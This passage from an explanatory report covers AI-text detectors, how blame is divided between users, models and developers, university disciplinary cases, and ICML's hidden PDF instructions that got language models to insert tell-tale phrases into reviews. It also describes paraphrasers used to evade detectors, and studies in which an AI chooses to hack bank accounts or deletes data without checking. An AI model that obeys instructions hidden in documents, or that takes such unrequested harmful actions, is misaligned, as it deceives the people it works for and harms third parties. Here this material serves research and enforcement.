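*MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and separates the scope of the AI's editing from its intensity, then multiplies the two to get an overall score. If AI completely rewrote a tenth of one advert and lightly changed all of another, both could score 0.1, but only the first would have a small passage worth investigating.

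Shan and colleagues compared EditLens with their own 14 measurements and found that the two have opposite strengths. The EditLens figures below are for the stronger of the two versions they tested. Each figure is the percentage of random pairs of texts that a method would rank correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Edited or fully AI-generated? | Edited or fully human? |
|---|---|---|
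| 14 measurements | 98% | 80% |
| EditLens | 85% | 97% |
| Average of both scores | 99% | 94% |

AI editing left the texts' vocabulary close to that of the human originals, so the simple measurements often missed it. EditLens is therefore the better choice for a monitor checking whether AI touched a text at all. A monitor checking whether a person wrote the original should use both EditLens and the simple measurements.

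### Four levels of involvement

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, classify text as fully human, low AI involvement, high AI involvement or fully AI. "Low" means that AI reworded the text sentence by sentence, and "high" means that it could also restructure the text. The data comes from 600 news articles, 599 very short stories and 204 introductions to scientific papers, which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote or continued. A classifier trained on these examples was 97–98% accurate on news and 97–99.7% on stories. On the scientific introductions, it was 93% accurate for Claude's text but only 73% for GPT-4o's.

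The researchers then reworded the AI-involved texts with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model designed to evade detection. These are the results for news articles when the classifier had trained on GPT-4o's text:

| Test set | Trained on ordinary examples | Also trained on examples reworded once |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 98% | 99% |
| Text by Claude instead of GPT-4o | 94% | 91% |
| Includes text that DIPPER reworded once | 77% | 95% |
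| Includes text that DIPPER reworded once or twice | 67% | 93% |
| Includes text that GPT-5.1 reworded | 62% | 87% |

Training the classifier on reworded text improved its accuracy a great deal, even on text paraphrased by GPT-5.1, which was not used in training. But at 87% accuracy, about one label in eight is still wrong.

Some of those "wrong" labels are debatable. Zhao and colleagues keep a text's original class after the rewording, so if one AI lightly polishes an article and DIPPER then rewrites it completely, they still count "low" as the correct label. A university might reasonably call that heavy use of AI.

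### How many flagged texts are innocent?

A false positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 1% of flagged texts are innocent. That share also depends on how common violations are. Suppose that a rule bans AI text, and that a detector catches 90% of the texts that break it and wrongly flags 1% of the others. With 10,000 texts (all figures are **invented**):

| | One text in ten breaks the rule | One in a hundred does |
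|---|---|---|
| Texts that break the rule | 1,000 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 900 | 90 |
| Innocent texts | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Flagged wrongly | 90 | 99 |
| Innocent share of flagged texts | 90 / 990 = 9% | 99 / 189 = 52% |

In the second case, a panel that punished everyone the detector flagged would be wrong more often than right. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) made the same argument against a competing detector that wrongly flagged 9.24% of human texts.

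A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about one of the 9,900 innocent texts, so only about 1% of flagged texts would be innocent.

But only a large test can establish a false positive rate that low. If a detector makes no mistakes on n human texts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). That limit is 0.03% for the 9,687 texts in Desai and colleagues' study and 0.6% for a test with 495 texts. If one text in a hundred broke the rule, a rate of 0.6% would make about 40% of flagged texts false positives.

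### Who gets wrongly flagged

Early detectors wrongly flagged many essays by people writing in a second language. Likelihood methods are especially prone to this error because people with smaller vocabularies tend to choose more predictable words. The best current detectors make far fewer mistakes overall, so the early results are a poor guide to their accuracy.

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages that established writers wrote before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, counting any flag as an error, and also compared Pangram 4 with a freely available detector.

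| Human texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 495 passages (Epoch AI) | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 |
| | GPTZero | 0 |
| | Originality.ai | 19 (3.8%) |
| 20,100 web pages (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*) | Pangram 4 | 2 (0.01%) |
| | Freely available detector | 1,593 (7.9%) |

A writer's risk therefore depends heavily on which detector the monitor uses. It can also depend on what they write, since 16 of Originality.ai's 19 mistakes were on fiction.

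A detector's low overall false positive rate can hide a higher one in a small group. If second-language writers made up 2% of a test, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them and nobody else, the overall rate would be 0.02%. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) notes that Pangram 3.3 has a lower false positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how low the rate is. A university could measure this rate by running its detector on essays that its second-language students wrote before ChatGPT existed.

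*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran this kind of check on old admissions essays, though not specifically on those by second-language writers. GPTZero and Pangram both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. When "mixed" labels and low-confidence results also counted, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher when "mixed" labels counted. A panel that treats "mixed" as evidence of a violation therefore loses much of the accuracy that makes these detectors useful.

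When someone has used AI only to polish their writing, a flag may be partly right. Thai and colleagues note that detectors with only two labels, "human" and "AI", often labeled polished text "AI". Newer detectors do this much less. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, which relays the developer's own figures, Pangram 4 labels polished student writing as fully AI in 0.01% of cases, down from 0.18% for the previous version. The student may still get an "AI-assisted" label, and whether that is a problem depends on the rule.

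Definitions of AI text also vary. The tests Desai and colleagues used count a human text as AI text after any AI edit. In one test, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies a label only once the editing passes a threshold, so the two can label a spell-checked essay differently, with each correct by its own definition.

### What detectors miss

Epoch AI also had three models read five samples of an author's writing and then write about 500 words in that author's style. The detectors caught nearly everything the models wrote from a basic prompt, but they missed 10–18% of these imitations, and 24–29% of the scientific ones. Pangram does better against "humanizers", tools that disguise AI text. Its developer says it caught 98.83% of text across 13 of them, according to The Decoder (2026). Detection is also weaker outside English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated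 web content* found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of non-English machine text.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proved that even the best possible detector gets worse as AI text becomes more like human text. The 2026 results suggest that ordinary AI text is still easy to distinguish from human text, but that imitation makes this harder. The lack of a flag is therefore only moderate evidence that a person wrote the text, particularly if the writer had a reason to hide the AI's help.

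### Why a correct flag doesn't settle blame

Even a perfect detector would label "No children" as machine-written in versions A and B, and as human-written in version C, where the landlord retyped it.

Dycke and colleagues tested detectors against rules that depend on more than wording. One rule allowed AI sentences only if the writer had asked for language polishing. Another banned AI sentences that directly answered the assignment or contained a key idea.

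| What the detector had to find | GPTZero F1 | Pangram F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that were at least half AI-written | 91% | 93% |
| AI-written sentences | 87% | 85% |
| AI sentences that broke the rule on ideas | 45% | 44% |
| AI sentences that broke the polishing rule | 26% | 25% |

The drop is partly due to the last two rows having fewer violations, which makes a high F1 harder to get. But Pangram also flagged 60% of the sentences that the polishing rule allowed. It couldn't avoid this, because the rule depends on what the writer asked for, and the detector's input doesn't include the request.

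Detectors that judge wording also miss ideas that a person takes from a model. When Rajendhran and colleagues had people write 50 stories from AI outlines, three detectors of AI prose flagged between 0% and 8% of them. Some general-purpose models are much better at recognising AI ideas. In Desai and colleagues' tests on texts that people had written from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of cases, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30%. The advert may be harder to judge than a story, because it has one short exclusion rather than a whole plot. Even if the idea did come from a model, the landlord might have asked for it, for instance by requesting "some ways to put off families".

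Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, gives a similar example from research. One researcher has a model construct an argument and accepts it almost unread. Another develops the same argument through a long, critical exchange with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up and get identical text. No detector, however finely it divides the text, could identify which researcher had done the thinking.

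A detector is most useful when the dispute is about whether AI wrote the text. If the landlord claims never to have used AI, a flag from a reliable detector is strong evidence against that claim. If the landlord admits using AI but claims that the model added the exclusion unasked, a flag is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it doesn't help settle the dispute.

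## When a contribution deserves blame

The tenant who had a neighbour's abusive message translated for the police steered the model to produce abuse but did nothing wrong. The landlord in version B, who posted the model's draft unchanged, may have done something wrong even though the model added the exclusion unprompted. A monitor who has found the cause of a violation therefore still has to ask what each person knew and could have done about it.

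### The conditions for blame

Philosophers usually hold that a person is open to praise or blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Under a psychological theory called the Path Model of Blame, blame for unintended harm also depends on whether the person had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether they were able to. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues used these two questions in an experiment with mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026). A monitor can combine these ideas into four conditions: the person contributed to the violation, knew of it or could have foreseen it, could have prevented it, and had a duty to check.

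The landlord meets three of the four conditions in every version of the advert. The landlord contributed by posting it and could have prevented the violation by deleting two words, and anyone who publishes a 120-word advert can fairly be expected to read it. The versions differ in what the landlord knew.

In version A, the landlord knew that the advert would exclude children but perhaps not that this was unlawful. Ignorance of the facts is usually a good excuse. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, give the example of someone who sweetens a friend's tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic. They argue that not seeing why a known fact matters morally is a much weaker excuse. Ignorance of the law falls between the two. It is a weaker excuse for a landlord who typed "no kids", since HUD publishes almost exactly that example, than for one who asked for "quiet professionals",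 which many people would think harmless.

In version C, the landlord may deserve little blame for the request but a good deal for the edit, because they read "not suitable for children" and made it blunter. The causal finding is still "compounded", but that doesn't halve the blame, just as two burglars who carry out a safe together are each fully guilty.

The listing site may also be to blame, because it can foresee unlawful drafts that a single landlord can't. In the invented replay test, 2% of the drafts the model wrote from a neutral request excluded children. A landlord who posts one advert faces a small risk, but a site that generates 10,000 can expect about 200 unlawful drafts. The site knows this if it has tested the model, which it probably should have done.

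### Posting without reading

Suppose that in version B the landlord never read the draft and so didn't know about the exclusion. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two views of when people are to blame for such ignorance. According to volitionism, they are to blame only if they were aware that they ought to find out more. According to attributionism, they are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

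A landlord who thought "I should check this" and posted anyway is culpable under volitionism, and probably under attributionism too. If checking never occurred to the landlord, they are not culpable under volitionism, but under attributionism their blame depends on why they didn't think of it. The reason might be indifference to who gets turned away, or just twenty good drafts in a row. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that a system that appears to exercise judgment can make its users less vigilant. This partly excuses the landlord and is a reason to look at how the listing site presents its drafts.

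The landlord might also say that nobody could have foreseen this particular phrase. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes an open debate about whether people must foresee the consequences they are responsible for. A sensible middle position is that the landlord needed to foresee only the kind of problem, in this case that an unread advert might say something it shouldn't.

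Carelessness also deserves blame only if taking care would have prevented the violation. If the landlord would have spotted "No children" by reading the draft, then not reading it contributed to the violation. If only a housing lawyer would have recognised the offending phrase, a careful landlord would have posted it too, so the landlord's carelessness doesn't explain the violation.

### Full blame, little credit

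Now suppose that the unread advert is excellent and lets the flat in a day. Few people would praise the landlord's writing, yet many would blame the landlord if it said "No children". Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, defend this difference. Their argument can be set out as follows, with the fourth premise left mostly implicit in the original:

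1. People can deserve blame for a bad outcome through recklessness or negligence, even if they didn't intend it.
2. People deserve credit for a good outcome only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice.
3. A language model lets people produce text with little of any of these.
4. Using a model doesn't remove the duty to take care over what one publishes.
5. Therefore, a user can deserve blame for bad text but little credit for good text produced in the same way.

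The first premise has wide support, and many legal standards reflect it, though volitionists would reject it for people who had no idea they were being careless. It shows only that a careless user can deserve some blame. *What Makes Creation Human* (2026) describes users as "losing on both sides" because they take full responsibility but share the credit. Showing that a careless user deserves all the blame would take a further argument, because negligence normally deserves less blame than intent. For example, a landlord who posts "No children" without reading it is less blameworthy than one who typed it.

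Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as talent. An editor who rejects nine drafts and recognises that the tenth is right has contributed judgment, even if they wrote little of the text. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that journalists who use AI should keep credit for verifying claims, interpreting sources and taking final responsibility. Porsdam Mann and colleagues could accept this, but their conclusion would then apply to fewer people.

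The third premise is the weakest, because it is true of some users and false of others. *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs* (Khosrowi, Finn and Clark, 2024) contrasts two people using an image generator. Jake types "cat on a mat" and is happy with whatever appears. Jill starts with her own sketch and works through a long series of images until one matches what she had in mind. The asymmetry applies to Jake but hardly to Jill. It would also apply to someone who hired a ghostwriter and published the result unread. The asymmetry therefore comes from low effort, and AI matters because it lets people produce so much more with little effort.

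Known weaknesses in a model can strengthen the fourth premise, since a tool that makes mistakes needs more checking. But people can only have a duty to check what they are able to check. A landlord can read the draft but can't inspect the system prompt behind it.

If the argument is right, people have a reason to hide their use of AI, because admitting it loses them credit and doesn't protect them from blame. Ye cites interviews with journalists in Chinese newsrooms who kept quiet about using AI for fear of seeming lazy or less rigorous. A monitor should therefore be careful about treating concealment as a sign of guilt, because a writer may have hidden the AI's help to protect their reputation, without knowing that the text broke a rule.

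### Robin's blog post

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary people judge this way. In a preregistered experiment, 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it. Robin used a standard model such as ChatGPT, a model personalised on Robin's own past writing, or information from the internet without AI. The post contained either useful information that helped many people or disinformation that harmed them. Each participant read one version and rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it").

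The table shows how using AI changed the average rating, compared with writing the post by hand. Bold figures are statistically significant. A programming error spoiled the no-AI condition in Singapore, so it doesn't appear.

| | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | **−18.5** | **−24.7** | **−11.8** |
| Credit, personalised model | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 |
| Blame, standard model | **+11.4** | +5.5 | −3.1 |
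| Blame, personalised model | **+13.2** | +2.7 | +2.2 |

Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but didn't significantly reduce Robin's blame in any of them. In the UK, it increased the blame. These results fit the asymmetry well, though the British result goes beyond it, perhaps because participants there saw relying on AI as careless in itself.

Personalisation restored most of the lost credit. Robin got significantly more credit with the personalised model than with the standard one in the UK, the US and Singapore, though not in China. Robin did the same amount of work on this post in both cases, so participants seem to have counted the effort behind the earlier writing. Personalisation made no significant difference to blame except in China, where it added 5.3 points. That effect was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for participants'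 attitudes to AI and experience with it.

Participants also gave more blame than credit overall, but that comparison is shaky, because a 70 for blame may not mean the same as a 70 for credit. A more important limit for attribution is that participants rated only Robin, so they couldn't assign any blame to the model or its developer. The data are also from 2023, when most people had little experience with these tools.

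### Many hands, no hands and the nearest hand

Khosrowi and colleagues think that the user, the developer, the people whose work trained the model, and sometimes the model itself create each AI output together, so it is a mistake to look for one responsible party. Each member's share depends on features such as how different the output would have been without their contribution, how directly they shaped it, and how much control, originality and effort they contributed. Developers contribute less directly because they build a system and don't write any one advert, but they are still responsible for the system's general tendencies, such as producing toxic text.

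Khosrowi and colleagues give the example of a user who enters an innocent prompt and gets images full of racist stereotypes. They find it implausible to hold that user responsible, and they warn that calling the system a "mere tool" can shift too much responsibility onto users.

This conflicts less with Porsdam Mann and colleagues than it seems to, because the two papers are mostly about different events. Khosrowi and colleagues consider only what the system first returns, while the asymmetry argument concerns people who use the text. In version B, the landlord isn't to blame if "No children" appears in a draft, but may be to blame for posting it.

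The list of features was also designed for credit and doesn't fully apply to blame. Hours of effort strengthen a claim to credit, but a landlord who spent all afternoon on an unlawful advert isn't more to blame because of the effort. The list also leaves out any duty to check, and people are often to blame for an omission because they had such a duty.

Spreading responsibility this widely could leave nobody accountable. The landlord didn't write the words, the developer never saw the advert, and the listing site didn't check it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Ye describes a related problem, "unowned judgment", in which a claim or decision shaped by AI enters important work with nobody prepared to answer for it. Ye proposes identifying in advance which judgments a person must understand, endorse and be able to defend.

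In version B the gap is smaller than it seems, because the landlord can be held responsible for not reading and the site for the 2%. A gap remains if no reasonable test would have revealed the violation and no reasonable reader would have noticed it. The harm might then be nobody's fault, as with some accidents, although the law may still make someone pay for it.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite mistake, in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident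 primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that the coverage overlooked the designers who left out the indicator and the managers who had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters.

Our landlord has real control over a short advert because reading it is easy. But suppose a letting agency tells an employee to approve 2,000 AI-written adverts a day, each about 120 words long. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take almost 17 hours. The employee is formally required to check the adverts but can't, so the blame belongs with whoever set the quota.

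### How people judge users, models and developers

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, let participants judge the AI as well as the user. In five studies, people in the UK and US read about an AI that hacked bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 for cause, blame and how far it could have foreseen the outcome, and estimated how likely the theft would have been without that party. The ratings were separate and didn't have to add up to 100. One study varied how much the AI decided for itself:

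| | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asked for money; AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| User mentioned needing funds; AI chose to get money and to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The first row resembles a steered violation and the other two resemble a volunteered one, and the main blame shifts as expected. But the user in the last row gave no instruction and still received an average blame score of 49. A landlord who made an innocent request might face the same suspicion.

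The first row also shows people departing from the but-for test. Participants thought the theft was about equally unlikely without the user (24) and without the AI (22), yet they rated the user much higher for both cause and blame. Blaming the user more is defensible because the user chose the crime, but rating the user higher for cause mixes cause with blame, which a monitor needs to keep separate.

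Another study reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Combining the two studies gives average blame for a human and an AI that did the same thing:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked accounts when told to | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other for money, without mentioning hacking | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as the way to get money | 94 | 74 |

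The human got at least 20 points more blame than the AI in every row. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, whereas a human who receives a criminal instruction can refuse. That is a reasonable basis for blaming a person more, but it doesn't help establish who caused the violation, since the consequences of an act don't depend on who performed it.

In a further study, the researchers added a developer that had either ignored worrying security tests or never run them. Participants judged the developer about the same in both cases. They rated the developer as causal as the user when the user had ordered the hacking, and as causal as the AI when the AI had chosen it. Compared with the earlier study, adding the developer lowered ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but largely didn't change ratings of the AI. Carro and Lagnado take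 this as evidence against a responsibility gap. It shows that people are willing to hold developers responsible for an autonomous system, but a survey can't settle whether developers deserve to be held responsible.

Describing the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, changed how much blame the user received. When the user had asked only for money, it cut the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. By the counterfactual tests, extra detail about the software shouldn't change the user's role. A panel that hears a long technical account of an AI system may blame the user less for no good reason.

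The effects may differ in size for a property advert, since bank robbery is a very different case and some of these comparisons are between groups recruited for different studies. A panel can still guard against them by assessing each party separately against the four conditions before comparing the parties.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would rank the parties by fault but not give each one's percentage. Their 199 mock jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, obligation and capacity to prevent the harm, then divided up the fault. After the researchers had ruled out blaming the AI itself, a party with more "yes" answers got at least as much fault as one with fewer in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. When a juror gave the same answers for two parties, their shares were within 10 points of each other only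 37% of the time, against 27% at random.

### What "blame the model" could mean

Many people blame the AI itself. In one scenario in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in chatbots, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Others reject the idea. One participant in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) wrote that "blame cannot be assigned to software".

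People who blame "the AI" might mean the model's makers. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment allows a rough test. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. If "the AI" had meant "the company", the AI's share should have gone to the company.

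Of the participants who passed the comprehension check, 36% had blamed the AI in at least one scenario, and most of their answers didn't follow that pattern. In 73% of the cases where the AI had a share, some of it went to the user or the victim. Part of this may be arithmetic, because people may simply have scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. Even allowing for that, the victim or user gained extra blame in 27% of cases. Three participants had started from the same division:

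| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One scaled up the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The last participant cut the company's share even though the AI's 15% had become available, so for that person, blaming the AI wasn't a way of blaming the company. Blaming an AI also had little to do with thinking of it as human, since people who saw more agency or feeling in the AI systems they used were barely more likely to assign fault to one.

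Some participants had reasons for blaming the AI separately. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first", and none to the company, which hadn't been directly involved. That reason describes how the system failed, but it doesn't make the system blameworthy in the way a careless employee would be, since an employee can understand the rule, explain the mistake and accept a penalty. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that current models can't be accountable for a text in this sense, which is why leading journals won't list them as authors.

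"The model is to blame" can still mean that the model added the violation without being asked, which a replay test can check. It can also mean that someone should correct the model, which is worth doing whether or not anyone was at fault. Neither meaning identifies which people, if any, failed in a duty. If a panel records only that the model was to blame for "No children", the experiment suggests that some readers will shift that blame to the landlord, or even to the family the advert turned away.

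## Discipline in universities and peer review

If a university bans AI help with an essay, its panel has to decide whether a model wrote the essay. If one did, the student is usually responsible, so the panel doesn't need to divide blame between the student and the model. The evidence is often a detector score or a grader's impression of the style, and courts have started to rule on how universities use it.

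### Adelphi University and Orion Newby

Orion Newby, who has autism, started at Adelphi, a private university in New York State, in August 2024 and joined its support programme for students with such conditions. That November he submitted a history essay on Christianity and Islam, which he had worked on with a tutor from the programme. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI.

In the report, the professor cited a score of 100% from Turnitin, a detector that many universities use. According to Newsday, he also wrote that the essay didn't sound like Newby or any other college student. He and Newby disagreed about whether Newby had admitted using Grammarly. Newby said a tutor had helped with his grammar. He denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors his parents had run, both of which put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

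Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The penalty was mild, but a second offence could have led to expulsion. The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. Newby appealed, complaining that he'd had no fair hearing and no adviser. Two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence good enough.

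Newby sued in July 2025. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline, and step in only if a decision has no rational basis or the university hasn't substantially followed its own rules. The judge, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, found four faults:

- The professor's email undermined the accusation on which everything else rested.
- Adelphi's Student Bill of Rights promised an adviser of the student's choice, and Newby didn't get one.
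- The officer ignored the two favourable detector results, although Adelphi's conduct code required findings to rest on a preponderance of the relevant information, meaning that guilt is more likely than not.
- The officer who made the decision also decided the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

On 28 January 2026 Marber annulled the finding, cancelled the penalty and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The order didn't include the tuition refund Newby had also asked for.

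The court ruled that Adelphi had no sound basis for concluding that Orion Newby used AI. It did not decide whether he had used it, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found he hadn't.

The first fault is the most debatable, because the email can be read as friendly advice about procedure from a professor who still believed his own report. The other three would probably have been enough without it. Newby's detector results were also weak evidence, since a family can try several detectors and submit only the results that help. The tutor, who worked for Adelphi's own programme, was a better source than any detector and could have described how Newby wrote the essay, but nothing in the decision suggests that the officer asked.

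### Comparing an essay with a chatbot's version

A University of Michigan student, suing as Jane Doe, objects to a different kind of evidence. Her instructor accused her three times of using AI in papers for an introductory course on great books, which she denies. According to her complaint, as reported in Government Technology's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*, he gave an AI her outline and his feedback, then treated the similarity between its output and her essay as proof.

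If the complaint is accurate, the method is circular. Two essays written from one outline will cover the same points in the same order, whoever writes them. Suppose the AI's version closely resembles the student's essay 90% of the time if she used AI and 75% of the time if she didn't (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is then 90/75, or 1.2, so the resemblance is very weak evidence that she used AI. As a control, the instructor could have generated AI versions from the outlines of essays that other students wrote under supervision, then checked how similar those pairs were.

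Doe also says that her writing is formal, meticulous and highly organised because of her anxiety and obsessive compulsive disorders, and that her instructor mistook this style for a sign of AI. The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues* quotes a post that the complaint attributes to the instructor, in which he worried that grading had made him "paranoid and inclined to see AI everywhere".

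The university found her responsible in December 2025, put her on probation and told her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. It paused her appeal during a civil rights review but kept the penalties in place. The instructor who had accused her was to grade her rewritten papers. She sued in February 2026. In July, Reason reported that the judge had refused to let her continue under a pseudonym. That ruling didn't address whether the accusation was fair, and her claims were still undecided.

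The University of Minnesota made a similar comparison, and its expulsion of the student was upheld on appeal. Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student, took an exam in August 2024 that allowed course materials but no AI. One grader ran the questions through an AI program and found the answers comparable to Yang's. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the hearing panel cited Yang's irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. The panel also trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, but didn't rely on AI-detection evidence. It concluded unanimously that Yang had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him.

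The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. Yang had chosen a formal hearing, where he had an advocate and could cross-examine witnesses. He complained that he received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end, but the court noted that he'd had months of notice of the charges and the AI evidence. Some of his other lawsuits are still open.

The court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the finding, so its ruling doesn't establish that the graders can recognise AI writing. A university could test whether graders can do this by mixing exam answers written before ChatGPT's release with AI answers and asking them to sort the two.

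### Evidence that doesn't depend on style

*A new headache for honest students* (Holtermann, 2025) describes the first of two easily confused disputes at the University of Houston-Downtown. Leigh Burrell got a zero on a mock cover letter worth 15% of her grade because her professor believed a chatbot had written it. Her Google Docs editing history contradicted this, and according to NextDraft's *I Know You Are But What Am AI?*, she eventually got her grade back.

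The second student, a senior, successfully appealed an F for allegedly handing in AI-generated assignments, Wallace (2026) reported in October in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*. The University of Houston-Downtown's *Academic Honesty Form* allows a dean to uphold, reject or modify the department chair's decision. Winning an appeal doesn't prove that the student wrote the work, and the Adelphi ruling didn't prove it for Newby either. But a successful appeal is far cheaper than a lawsuit; Newby's family told Newsday that they had spent six figures.

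In Dubai, the evidence favoured the university. In December 2023, its integrity officer alleged that the thesis of a master's student in international dispute resolution law wasn't his own work. An investigator concluded that he had generated parts of it with AI and copied other material without proper acknowledgement. The university dismissed him and rejected his internal appeal, so he sued for reinstatement and Dh100,000 (about $27,000).

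A student dismissed over an AI-generated thesis argued that AI detectors are unreliable. Ali, in *Dubai court upholds student's dismissal over AI-generated thesis misconduct*, reports that the Court of Cassation rejected his final appeal on 29 October 2026 because doubts about detectors didn't invalidate the other evidence. A court-appointed expert had found inaccurate or fabricated legal references in the thesis, along with nonexistent or misrepresented court rulings.

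False references are a stronger kind of evidence, because anyone can look up a ruling, and a law student is responsible for citing real ones whether or not a model invented the false ones. They still need careful checking, since references that looked invented in the Groningen thesis case turned out to be real. The expert's report in that case came only after the student had sued. A university that relies on false references should list them before it decides, while the student can still produce the sources.

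### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

Conferences have a similar problem with peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers. For each submission, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to nominate a "reciprocal reviewer" for other people's papers. For 2026 it adopted two policies on reviewers' use of language models. According to ICML, Policy A banned them, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

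Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers enforced the ban:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, visible to a language model but not to a human reader, to include both phrases in the review.
3. They looked for each paper's two phrases in its Policy A reviews.
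4. A person inspected every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was merely mentioning it.

The chance of picking any particular pair is below one in ten billion. The risk to an honest reviewer is somewhat higher, because a normal review may contain several phrases from the dictionary. Suppose it contains 20 (an **invented** figure). The chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is about

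(20 / 170,000)² ≈ 1 in 72 million

The conference received roughly 80,000 reviews, so even if every one was honest, the expected number of accidental matches would be about 0.001.

This risk hardly depends on how a person writes, because the organisers chose the phrases at random. A formal writer is no more likely than anyone else to use both phrases by chance, whereas a detector may flag prose for being formal or predictable.

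The ICML organisers found that 506 reviewers had written 795 offending reviews, about 1% of all reviews. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers (about 2% of submissions) whose designated reciprocal reviewers had written offending reviews. They also removed 51 people as reviewers and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews were offending.

The evidence suited Policy A unusually well because the policy banned almost any use of a model, so ICML didn't need to know what a reviewer had asked the model to do. The same two phrases would have been much weaker evidence of a violation in a Policy B review, because the reviewer might have asked only for polishing. Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that they weren't judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews.

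The method misses many violations. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or edit the phrases out of the review, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that another AI conference found 21% of its reviews in 2025 were likely AI-generated. That figure covers any AI-generated review, whether or not it broke a rule, but it suggests that ICML caught mainly careless reviewers.

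Teachers also use hidden prompts. Michelle (2026) reports in *Alcorn State University Professor Catches 32 Students Using AI Chatbots On Midterm* that a professor hid one in a summer exam. Exams need an extra check because a blind student's screen reader may read a hidden instruction aloud, and the student may follow it in good faith.

### Objections to the trap and the penalty

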